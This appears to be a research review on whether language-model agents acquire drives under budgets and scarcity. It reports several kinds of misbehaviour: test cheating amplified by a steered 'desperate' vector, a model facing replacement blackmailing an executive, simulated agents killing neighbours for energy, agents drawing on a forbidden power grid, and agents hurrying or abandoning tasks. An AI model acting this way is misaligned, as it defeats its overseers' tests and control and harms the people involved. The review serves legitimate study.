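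However, the main reason to doubt such goals applies to long and short episodes alike. Training ignores consequences that come after an episode ends, and extending the episode from five minutes to a month only moves that cutoff. Longer episodes can also remove a misplaced motive, as they did when Shah's agents stopped hoarding shields. *Long-MDR* found that models made poor use of long attempts early in training, so its recipe lengthens the tasks in stages. Any habit of rushing learned under the early limits could then fade as the limits loosen.

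Long training can also produce persistent behaviour that has nothing to do with a motive. The K2 Team found that extensive long-horizon training made its small models prone to repetitive loops, and added a brief training stage to counter the loops. In one agent record the team collected, an agent whose terminal had hung repeated the same useless action 819 times, writing new reasoning each time.

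A task's content therefore seems to matter more than its length. A short task in which an agent's cash repeatedly runs low and recovers would probably teach saving better than a programming task a hundred times as long in which nothing runs out.

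## What training on budgets and long trajectories does to language-model agents

Most language-model agents train on tasks where nothing important runs out, but developers can change that by giving an agent a budget and scoring how well the agent keeps to it. This training might make the agent thrifty in general, which would be a step towards a drive, or it might only teach the agent to follow whatever limit it is given.

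### Training agents to keep to a budget

Tom Lamb and colleagues at Apple and Oxford report the most detailed experiment of this kind in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (October 2026). They trained two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, mainly on AppWorld, where an agent does everyday digital chores by writing Python to operate simulated apps.

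The budget limited steps (each block of code is one step), calls to the apps, or tokens, and the team trained a separate agent for each type of limit. The team drew each attempt's budget at random from six values, which for the larger model ranged from 10 to 29 steps. The agent read its total budget at the start and its remaining budget after each step. It also got advice on how to use less of it, such as putting several app calls into one block of code.

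The team compared ten rules for making the reward depend on the budget. Four of them work as follows, where c is the agent's spending divided by its budget:

- *Gate* gives 1 for solving the task within budget and 0 for anything else.
- *Gate-Neg* is the same, except that any overspending scores −1.
- *Linear-Cost* gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, then subtracts c/2, up to a maximum of 1.
- *Sigmoid-Gate* subtracts nothing within budget. Beyond it, the deduction grows smoothly from 0 towards 1.

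Suppose the budget is 10 steps and the agent solves the task in 15. The first column of scores shows how each rule scores this attempt. For comparison, the other two show scores for attempts that stay within budget.

| Rule | Solved in 15 steps | Solved in 8 steps | Failed in 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear-Cost | 0.25 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 0.54 | 1 | 0 |

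Of these four, only Linear-Cost rewards the agent for finishing with steps to spare, so it seems the most likely to teach the agent to save steps for their own sake. Gate-Neg gives a higher reward for giving up within budget than for solving the task over budget. Both have counterparts in the training of large models, Linear-Cost in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Gate-Neg in Kimi K3. Training compares each attempt only with others at the same task and budget, so the agent learns nothing from Gate when every attempt goes over budget, while Sigmoid-Gate still gives smaller overruns a higher reward.

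The original models did not reliably keep to a budget even when they knew it. With 36 steps allowed, the 9B model solved 37 per cent of tasks within budget and the 4B model solved 19 per cent. Training on success alone improved this, but the resulting agents used about the same amount of resources whatever their budget. Agents trained with the better budget rules succeeded within budget more often, and they generally used more steps and tokens when allowed more. The number of app calls they made depended mainly on how hard the task was.

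Agents trained with three of the rules also made more app calls per step when the budget was smaller, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget. These averages include only attempts that finished within budget, and attempts with more calls per step are more likely to finish in 10 steps, so the real adjustment may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

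The skill carried over to budgets outside the training range and to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps. It also carried over, without further training, to ASTRA, a benchmark of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios involving email, calendars and messages. This is better evidence of transfer than most studies of language-model budgets offer, but ASTRA was not a very different setting, because the team gave it the same Python interface as AppWorld and described the step budget in the same words.

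The ranking of the rules is less certain than the overall improvement, because most comparisons use only one training run per rule. When the team repeated training for one rule, the runs differed by about ten percentage points at some budgets.

### Hesitation near the limit

Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally stayed within budget most often, but they left more tasks unsolved. Their rate of success within budget averaged 6.0 percentage points below that of the best rule at each budget, compared with 3.3 points for Gate. Lamb and colleagues suspect that the penalty makes agents hesitant as they approach the limit.

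Hesitating would make sense, just as giving up made sense for the controller that was about to exceed its token budget. If an agent near its limit has a 30 per cent chance of finishing in time and a 50 per cent chance of exceeding it, the expected reward for continuing is 0.3 under Gate but −0.2 under Gate-Neg, while the reward for giving up is 0.

Hesitating then earns the most reward, and the agent can learn to do it without anything like anxiety. The hesitation would start to look like a drive if it also appeared where overspending did no harm, but the team did not test this. The same caution applies to "context anxiety", a name developers have given to deployed models' habit of wrapping up early as their context fills.

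Penalties could also lead an agent to avoid tools for a less sensible reason. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties on tool use early in training may stop an agent from exploring its tools, so it learns to avoid them altogether instead of learning when they help. Such an agent would look extremely thrifty even with a large budget, but it would be avoiding tools because it had never learned what they were good for, much as an animal may ignore a food it has never eaten while hungry.

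### Following a number and keeping count

In all of Lamb's tests, the agent could read how much of its budget was left. Some agents mentioned the number in their reasoning. One agent, given 7 turns in a small gridworld, wrote that its route "should take 5 turns maximum, well within my 7 turn budget". It then sent seven moves in one turn and finished in four turns. This is planning around a stated limit, and nothing about it suggests a need that persists across tasks.

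The team did not test whether agents would keep saving if the budget number were removed. They also acknowledge that they did not test the number's effect separately from that of the advice on how to save. But the advice was the same at every budget, so it can't by itself explain why agents spent less when the budget was smaller.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing test in *One Policy, Any Budget* by removing part of the budget display during training. Their agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia, with a budget of at most five searches. For the first fifth of training, an agent saw at every turn how many searches it had used and how many remained, and was prompted to consider whether another was worthwhile. After that, it was told only its total budget at the start.

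These agents did well without the running count, and restoring it did not help. Agents that had seen the count throughout training did noticeably worse without it, especially on small budgets. Lamb's agents always had a running count too, so they might also budget badly without one.

Even so, Sun's agents didn't need an internal record of how many searches they had left. They still had the total and could count their earlier searches in the text.

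Sun's reward also included a bonus for leaving searches unused, provided the answer was correct. This could have made agents too reluctant to search, so the team used about 12,600 questions to compare an agent trained with the bonus to one trained without it. The agent trained with the bonus correctly answered 417 questions that the other got wrong, and missed 77 that the other got right. It still had searches left in only 41 of those 77, so on this kind of task the bonus rarely made the agent stop too soon.

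### Saving without a stated limit

An agent trained with a stated limit can learn to save when the limit is tight and not otherwise, as with DeepSeek's effort number. A penalty that applies whether or not the instructions mention a limit seems more likely to produce a general habit of saving.

Developers use both kinds. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with a length penalty and a stated level of effort. The length penalty in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) is instead based on comparing attempts with one another. When enough attempts at a task succeed, the successful ones that run well past a reference length lose some reward. This rule depends on difficulty, since it doesn't apply to tasks the model rarely solves.

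Penalties like these can have large effects. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a 7B model averaged 2.77 tool-using turns when rewarded for answering correctly with as little tool use as possible, down from 6.83 when rewarded for correctness alone. Accuracy did not fall. Many of the calls were evidently unnecessary, so the model may simply have learned which ones to skip.

An agent can make fewer tool calls without trying to save them. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports two reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model and differed only in their training data. Tool calls per attempt rose by 31 per cent in one run and fell by 8 per cent in the other. The original model had often got stuck repeating badly formed tool calls, and the second run taught it to stop. On one financial task, its tool calls fell from 55 to 6. Anyone who measured only the number of calls could mistake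 this gain in competence for thrift.

### How well agents judge what they still need

Whether an agent is short of a resource depends on how much it has left and how much more the task will require. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, could estimate how much more a task would require. The researchers first recorded each model working without a budget, then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model to estimate a range for the amount still needed or to declare the task impossible. The tasks were solving Sokoban puzzles, searching for answers, fixing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

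The models' predictions were too optimistic. For all 20 combinations of model and task, their estimates were more often too low than too high. In attempts that ended in failure, the models still rated success as possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. They usually did not predict failure until the last fifth of the attempt.

The estimates were still useful. Lin's team calculated that stopping each attempt as soon as the model declared it impossible would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed attempts, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

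Lin and colleagues describe the models as continuing to work on tasks that are unlikely to succeed. This doesn't show an urge to keep going, because the models had no budget while they worked and were asked for their estimates only afterwards. They therefore had little reason to stop and could not act on those estimates.

Poor forecasts don't rule out a need state either. A hungry mouse registers that it lacks food now without having to predict how long the next meal will take to find. The results are better evidence about planning, since an agent that underestimates how much of its budget a task requires will save too little for it.

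Training improved the forecasts, but the gains transferred poorly. Training a 7B model to imitate correct answers raised its accuracy from 25.5 to about 90 per cent at judging whether a Sokoban attempt could still succeed. Predicting the range of budget the attempt still needed was much harder to learn. On a different task, trained models earned only 17 to 36 per cent of the reward they had earned on the original one.

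Lamb's agents did much better on a new benchmark, probably because what they had to learn was easier. "Three steps left" means the same thing in every task, but an agent has to work out anew how many steps each task still needs. A drive based on the agent's own sense of what it needed would face this harder problem.

### Stopping too early and going on too long

Training can change how long an agent keeps working, even without a budget. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied how the length of training examples affects agents. They used imitation, not reinforcement learning, training Qwen3-8B to reproduce about 59,000 records of a stronger model working at a computer's command line.

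The team made four versions of the agent by cutting off every record after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in a benchmark called Terminal-Bench.

| Records cut off at | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 78 | 24 | 10 hours |
| 8K tokens | 97 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12K tokens | 111 | 29 | 35 hours |
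| 16K tokens | 110 | 26 | 51 hours |

The 4K agent tended to stop too early. In a web-scraping task, it never recovered after encountering the bug it was supposed to fix, and it sometimes judged the faulty output acceptable. Its training probably explains this. The training data included the end of an attempt only when the record was short enough to fit the 4K limit, and it rarely included the stronger model recovering from a mistake late in a long task.

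The 16K agent was better at recovering from failure. When repairing an old Fortran program whose build always fails at first, it succeeded in seven of eight attempts, compared with three each for the 8K and 12K agents and two for the 4K agent. But on the website task, the 16K agent often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then kept correcting it or broke the script. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence. The 16K agent's successful attempts took 12.7 rounds of commands on average, compared with 10.8 for the 12K agent.

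The evidence that longer examples cause over-persistence is weaker than the evidence that short ones cause early stopping. The 16K agent succeeded more often at some tasks that take many rounds, which would raise its average number of rounds per success even if it never wasted a step. One of the team's two main examples, a task in the text editor Vim, also fits the claim poorly, because the 4K agent took 28 rounds on average, while the 8K agent took 13 and the 16K agent took 23. With eight attempts per task, the team treats differences of one or two successes as noise.

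These tendencies resemble drives a little because they persist across tasks, but a simpler explanation is that the agents learned from their examples when to continue and when to stop. The team did not look for an internal state behind the tendencies, and no resource was running low.

Changing the training examples changed the agent's behaviour. In one version, the team trained the agent first on 8K records, then on the half of the longer records whose later parts the 8K-trained agent could predict best. The resulting agent succeeded every time on a task about repairing a Python library, as did the ordinary 16K agent, but it took an average of 9.9 rounds rather than 17.5.

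Reinforcement learning might not produce the same pattern. If an agent keeps editing a working script until it breaks, the attempt fails, and outcome-based training makes that behaviour less likely. Imitation does not correct the behaviour in this way, because it does not train the agent on the outcomes of its own attempts. Neither method would correct an agent that wastes time but still succeeds, unless the reward took length into account.

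### Effects on unrelated tasks

If a penalty on spending taught a general motive, its effects should appear in tasks unrelated to the penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this kind, although the paper is about how corrections to a reward can backfire, not whether models acquire drives.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on general requests. A second model scored its answers, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each penalty and then tested them on trivia and multiple-choice questions.

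| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions did not change. Models trained without the penalty stayed as accurate and as confident as the original model, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the difference. A length penalty can therefore do considerable damage to behaviour it doesn't target.

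The model may have learned a short, assured style that it then used everywhere. Lamparth and colleagues point out that penalising length discourages hedging, and that scoring models tend to treat an answer without hedges as a confident one. A need to save tokens probably doesn't explain the effect. Such a need should weaken when the model has plenty of tokens, but the experiment never varied how many it had. The experiment also involved single replies from a small model, which is very different from an agent working for hours.

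A similar check on Lamb's agents would be fairly easy. An experimenter could delete every mention of a budget and count how many app calls the agents made per step. Agents trained on success alone made one. If the budget-trained agents also fell back to about one, they had been saving steps only because they saw a budget. If they still made nearly two, they had learned a habit that persisted without a stated budget, though it might only be a habit of writing efficient code. To tell such a habit from a need, the experimenter would also have to vary how scarce steps were and then remove every trace of the difference from the text.

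## How deployed language models behave when context or tokens run low

In September 2025, Cognition was rebuilding its programming agent, Devin, around Anthropic's new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and noticed that the model worked differently as its context window filled up. According to *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025), the model began to summarise its progress unprompted and made quicker decisions in order to finish. Sometimes it cut corners or left a task incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety".

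Cognition wrote that the model "consistently underestimates how many tokens it has left" and that these wrong estimates were very precise. To make the context window look bigger to the model, Cognition turned on a version Anthropic was testing with room for a million tokens, but capped use at 200,000. The model then went back to working normally.

A model that has used 170,000 tokens has 30,000 left in the ordinary 200,000-token window. With the larger window it appears to have 830,000 left, although Cognition will still stop it at 200,000. The length of the text and the work already done are the same in both cases, and only the apparent shortage differs, so neither length nor effort can fully explain the shortcuts. However, the evidence is one company's account of its own product, and it doesn't include figures for how often the model took shortcuts before and after the change.

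### The running count

Sonnet 4.5 had a feature that Anthropic calls context awareness. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, each request to the model begins with the size of its context window. After every tool call, the system adds an updated count, such as 35,000 tokens used and 165,000 remaining. This is meant to let the model plan a long job around the space it has instead of guessing. Anthropic launched the feature together with a tool for saving notes outside the window, and describes that tool in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*.

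Sonnet 4.5 kept underestimating how many tokens it had left, which is odd for a model with an exact count. The count updates only after tool calls, so the model may have made its own estimates in between, but this is a guess. Lin's team found that their models were too optimistic about how much a task still required, whereas Sonnet 4.5 was too pessimistic about how much it had left.

Cognition's remedy presumably worked by changing the model's count of its remaining tokens. A false count would affect the model's behavior whether that behavior came from a drive or a plan, so the remedy's success doesn't show which one was the cause.

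### Whether later models still do it

Anthropic's engineers saw the same behaviour when they used Sonnet 4.5 to build whole applications. In an engineering post about this work, Anthropic compares two ways to free up space in the context window. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. A reset clears the window and starts a new agent with a written handover. With compaction alone, Sonnet 4.5's anxiety could persist, so the engineers used resets.

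The agent's continued hurrying after compaction is the most drive-like detail of the case. Compaction frees space in the context window, so an agent that responded only to its remaining space should have stopped hurrying. But the summary might have mentioned that space was short, and an agent on a long job soon fills its window again. A useful test would be to remove every reference to length or limits from the summary and see whether the agent still hurried.

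The engineers were able to drop the resets with the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. The post says that Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that it was gone. Better training may explain the change, but Anthropic's current documentation states that only Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 receive the running count. If Opus 4.5 never received the count, the improvement doesn't show how it would have reacted to one.

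The behaviour has not disappeared entirely. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a June 2026 guide to a much stronger model, lists "context-budget concern" among the model's rare problems. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests starting a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its work. This happens most often when the developer's software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic advises developers to hide the countdown or, if they can't, to tell the model it has ample context left.

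So the cue still matters a lot. A state that met the third criterion would persist after the cue was gone. The most informative sessions would be ones where Fable 5 offered to stop without having seen a countdown, though even then the model could have inferred from the conversation's length that it was running out of context.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows Fable 5 and some other models a countdown of the tokens left for a whole job, so that they can prioritise and finish gracefully. Developers want this behaviour when the limit is real, but it is a fault when the model misjudges the limit or when the agent can save its progress and continue in a fresh context window. In the latter case, Anthropic suggests instructing the model to save its work as the limit approaches and never to stop a task early.

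Some agents have the opposite fault, and OpenAI's 2026 incident reports describe agents that persisted with a task when they should have stopped.

### Finding a "desperate" vector

Sonnet 4.5 is also the subject of the most detailed study of emotion-like states in a language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate".

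They first had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, without using the word itself or its close synonyms. There were 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion. The team then recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion they calculated

emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

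Finally, they removed the directions along which activity varied most in emotionally neutral text, since these probably reflected something other than emotion.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, the fear vectors became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, although little else in the message changed.

The "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to write words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". It was active when a user described losing their job, spending all their savings and receiving an eviction notice. It was also active in a programming session when the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. Activation of the "happy" vector fell at the same point.

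The model therefore seems to represent a shortage of tokens partly the way it represents a person in financial trouble. But the evidence is a single passage, which the team chose as an illustration. To show that the vector changes with the budget, researchers would have to measure it at many budget levels in many sessions, and separate the effect of the shortage itself from the effect of the model's remarks about it.

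### The effect on cheating

The team tested the vectors' effects on seven programming tasks that had no honest solution. In one, the model had to write a function that summed a list of numbers faster than ordinary Python can. It could admit that it couldn't meet the requirement, or it could cheat by using a shortcut formula. The formula would pass the tests because all the test lists happened to have evenly spaced numbers, but it would give wrong answers for other lists.

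In one attempt at this task, the "desperate" vector became more active each time the tests failed. Its activity stayed high while the model worked out the shortcut and fell once the tests passed. The team then used steering to test whether the vector contributed to the cheating. The table shows approximate cheating rates across the seven tasks. A strength of 0.1 means the added vector was a tenth of the usual size of the activity.

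| Vector | Cheating at strength −0.1 | Cheating at strength +0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 5% | 70% |
| Calm | 65% | 10% |

On the list task alone, the model cheated in 30 per cent of attempts without steering. Steering at half the maximum strength was enough to raise this to 100 per cent or lower it to zero, depending on the direction.

The model's text did not always reveal the intervention. When the team suppressed "calm", the model wrote in capitals and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased "desperate", it cheated just as readily on the list task, but its reasoning sounded composed. This is a reason to be wary of judging from tone alone whether a model is in a state like anxiety.

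The same vector also affected different kinds of behaviour. In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out about an executive's affair. It used blackmail in 22 per cent of attempts. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72 per cent, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so neither steering in itself nor negative emotion in general explains the increase. In another test, "desperate" made the model's replies to users harsher.

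The "desperate" vector comes closer to meeting the second criterion than any other internal state studied in language models for this purpose, since altering it changes several kinds of behaviour. It meets the first criterion much less well. Failed tests, deadlines and other people's troubles all activate it, so it seems to respond to pressure in general rather than to the level of any resource.

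The programming tests did not involve a shortage of tokens either. The study contains one example of a low budget activating "desperate", and good evidence that "desperate" leads to shortcuts in other situations. The team did not steer the model during a session in which tokens were running low, so the study does not establish that "desperate" explains context anxiety.

### No lasting emotional state

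Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. They did not find an emotional state held in persistent neural activity. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026), a shorter account of the study, gives the example of Claude writing a story, where the vectors follow the character's emotions for a while and may then return to Claude's own. A mouse's hunger, by contrast, persists while the mouse attends to something else.

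The team also looked for a longer-lasting emotional state. They created conversations in which a speaker had a particular emotion but hid it or talked about something unrelated, then trained a new probe to identify the emotion from the model's activity. The probe was right between 39 and 83 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing among the 15 emotions. But when the team ran it on ordinary documents, it responded weakly, and the passages it responded to most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the artificial conversations.

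This negative result is less decisive than it would be in an animal, because a language model can look back at any earlier part of its context window and so doesn't need to keep a state active to act on it later. In one test, a user said their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the network's later layers still differed between the two versions while the model processed the party description, and just before the model replied, the "happy" vector was substantially more active in the version where the marriage was going well.

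Something similar could happen with a token budget. The model might read that it has few tokens left, move on to other work, and take that earlier line into account whenever it becomes relevant. Its behaviour would be consistent for the whole session even though no part of the network had been continuously "anxious". For the third criterion, the text would sustain the state, as the body does in an animal. But clearing the text would end the state, which fits Anthropic's experience that a full reset cured context anxiety.

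The team also expect that language models have learned representations of hunger and fatigue from human writing. They studied emotions because assistants often express enthusiasm or concern but rarely express physical states outside role-play. Some of the 171 words, including "tired", "sleepy" and "worn out", are closer to fatigue than to emotion.

It should therefore be easy to find a "hunger" or "tired" vector in a language model, but finding one would be very weak evidence that the model has a need. The vector could simply be the model's concept of hunger, which it uses to write about hungry people. For example, when a user described cutting off family and friends in favour of the AI, the trained model's activity moved towards "weary". The user's isolation seems to have prompted this, since the model had done no long stretch of work that could have tired it.

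### What post-training changed

If long-horizon training creates these states, they should be missing or much weaker before that training. Sofroniew's team compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base version, which had learned to predict text but had not yet been turned into an assistant through post-training. They measured the vectors just before the model replied to a range of ordinary and difficult questions.

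Emotion vectors had broadly similar activity before and after post-training, with a correlation across emotions of 0.83 for neutral questions and 0.67 for difficult ones. Post-training increased the activity of vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced that of more intense emotions such as "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for both kinds of question. The model evidently learned most of these emotion vectors from human writing, and post-training adjusted how readily each one becomes active.

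The shift towards quieter emotions does not support the idea that post-training makes models more frantic in general. But the comparison used conversations rather than long jobs, and post-training includes much more than reinforcement learning. The team did not compare how the two versions react to a shrinking token budget, which would be the relevant test.

Emotion vectors were active in transcripts from the model's reinforcement learning. The "panicked" vector responded when an interface was stuck or the data seemed contradictory, and the "hysterical" vector responded when the model checked its answer over and over. If the model tended to succeed after such episodes, training could have strengthened whatever it did during them, but the transcripts don't show that this happened.

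### Panic in a Pokémon game

An older case involves a shortage inside a game. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon*, in which the player leads a team of creatures through battles. When the team was low on health or on the points it needs to use its moves, the model repeatedly reasoned about the need to heal or escape. Its play also got worse, and it sometimes forgot for long stretches to use a route-finding tool it had relied on before. Online viewers learned to recognise these episodes, which the report calls "panic".

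Healing a weak team is good play and needs no special explanation. Failing to use the route-finding tool is more interesting because it has no obvious benefit and resembles how strong needs crowd out other concerns in people. But Google's evidence comes from watching the model play, not from measuring its internal activity. The low health also remained visible in the game, so the behavior didn't require an internal state that persists after the cue is gone. And because players' guides and stories are full of narrow escapes, the model could have been imitating human panic.

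### Fatigue or a loss of accuracy

Language models also get worse at using information as their context grows, even when neither context nor tokens are running low. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy et al., 2025) tested whether models could find a fact that shares few words with the question. GPT-4o scored 99.3 per cent on short texts and 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens. That model is now old, but Anthropic still warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall decline as the token count rises, a problem known as context rot.

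In a 2025 internal test on complex searches, Anthropic found that clearing old tool results from an agent's context improved performance by 29 per cent, or 39 per cent when the agent could also save notes. Some of this gain may come from agents finishing jobs that would otherwise run out of context, rather than from better accuracy.

From outside, context rot can look like fatigue, because an agent that has worked for hours makes more mistakes. It could have contributed to the Pokémon episodes too. Google's report notes that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. Fatigue, however, should depend on the work done and push the agent to stop or switch, while context rot depends on the amount of text. Three changes would help to separate these from a reaction to an apparent limit:

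| Change | Context rot | Reaction to an apparent limit | Fatigue-like state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a larger window but keep the same text | No improvement | Improvement | No improvement |
| Remove old text but state the same remaining budget | Improvement | No improvement | Improvement only if the text sustained the state |
| Replace hard work with the same amount of idle text | Little improvement | No improvement | Improvement |

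Cognition in effect changed the model's apparent limit, and the model improved. Context anxiety is therefore mainly a reaction to an apparent limit, and the name is misleading if it suggests exhaustion.

In rare cases, deep into a long session, Fable 5 also says what it will do next and then stops without doing it, or asks for permission it doesn't need. According to Anthropic's guide, replying "continue" is enough to get it going again. A simpler explanation than fatigue is that the model misjudged whether it was its turn to act, since fatigue would not lift so easily.

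### Three explanations for context anxiety

The simplest explanation is that the model responds sensibly to a wrong estimate of how many tokens it has left. Suppose a job needs another 40,000 tokens and the model has 60,000 left but estimates that it has 20,000. If that estimate were right, it couldn't finish properly, so it makes sense to take a shortcut or write a summary for whoever continues the work. Correcting the estimate removes the reason to hurry, as Cognition found. This explains well when the behaviour appears, but not why the model's estimates were consistently too low.

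Training on tasks could explain that. An agent that reaches its limit in training usually fails, while one that stops a little early may still succeed, so outcome-based training can favour leaving a margin. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, guessed that Anthropic had trained the model on the habits of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which also summarises a conversation as the window fills. Such training would explain why Cognition saw the behaviour in a model that tracks its own context but not in earlier models. It would also resemble the training of Lamb's agents, which learned to adjust to a displayed budget, though they did so more accurately.

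Human writing seems less likely to be the main cause. All these models learned from it, yet Cognition first noticed the behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's engineers no longer saw it in Opus 4.5. Human writing may still influence what a model does once it detects a shortage. People who are running out of time or money cut corners, and the "desperate" vector, which the model appears to have inherited largely from human writing, makes the model more likely to do the same.

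The most likely explanation is that task training taught Sonnet 4.5 to act on its count of remaining tokens and to leave too large a margin, and that patterns from human writing may have made its response hastier. Researchers with access to the model could test the role of those patterns by letting the count fall to 20,000 tokens while steering the model towards "calm". If the model still estimated that it had little room left but no longer cut corners, an emotional pattern learned from human writing would be part of the cause. If it still finished as early and as carelessly, the estimate alone would probably be enough to explain the behavior.

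## Language models placed in simulated scarcity

Some researchers have a language model control a character in a simulated world, give the character an energy level that keeps falling, and watch what the model does as the level nears zero. Unlike the foragers that learned to survive from scratch, these models never trained in such a world, so if they fight or hoard, the tendency must come from their earlier training or from the wording of the prompt.

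### Sharing and killing

Sugarscape is a classic simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a version for eight language models in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* At each step, an agent uses 2 units of energy if it moves and 1 if it stays put. Food adds 50 units, and producing a child uses 150. An agent can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy.

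The prompt set no goal, but it stated that an agent whose energy drops below zero will "die". It also required each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings" at every step, which encourages the model to write like a character in a story.

When food was plentiful, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to. Most did so soon after they had enough energy to, but some built up much larger reserves first. In a later run with several models and a cap of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents often shared energy and occasionally attacked. GPT-4.1-mini agents rarely shared, and they mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached the cap, which looks a little like satiety.

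Masumori and Ikegami tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps, and it can gain at most another 20 by killing its neighbour. In some trials, the prompt also told the agents they were players in a simulation game. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, in which the prompt ordered an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of deadly poison.

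| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
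| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Only three of the eight models attacked in these trials. One agent sent its victim the message, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

The published averages imply six trials per model and prompt, so GPT-4o attacked in five of the six trials when it wasn't told about the game and in one when it was. If telling it made no difference, a gap that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. Masumori and Ikegami think the drop suggests that GPT-4o's attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. If the drop is real, I think it is evidence against one, because the agent's energy was still running out and a drive that responded to energy should still have produced attacks.

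### Refusing to cross the poison

Seven models obeyed the order every time when the path to the treasure was safe, and GPT-4o-mini obeyed half the time. Agents disobeyed in 17 of 48 attempts when poison was in the way, again assuming six attempts per model.

Refusing may simply have been sensible. The models that always obeyed moved about 7 cells north on average when there was poison, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that expects to die halfway loses nothing by refusing, because it doesn't expect to complete the task anyway.

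A single drive to survive should also appear in both tests, but the two tests seem to measure different things. GPT-4o's behavior fits a single drive, since it usually attacked and usually refused to cross the poison. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always crossed the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away and usually refused to cross.

### Taking more than survival requires

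In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested whether models take resources they don't need. In their simulation, DECIDE-SIM, four copies of one model try to last 13 turns, and each turn uses one unit of power. An agent can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units from a city grid. In the prompt, the researchers forbid using the grid because it powers hospitals and homes. They also tell the agent that its "primary goal is to survive", so an agent that tries to preserve itself is partly following instructions.

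An agent needs 12.5 units to last the whole simulation. Under scarcity, each agent starts with 10 and the battery holds another 10, so all four can survive by drawing 2.5 each. Under abundance, each starts with 30 and needs nothing more. For five of the 11 models, the table shows the average number of times the group used the grid, out of a possible 52.

| Model | Uses under abundance | Uses under scarcity | Agents surviving scarcity |
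|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 36.0 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 34.2 | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 31.3 | 100% |
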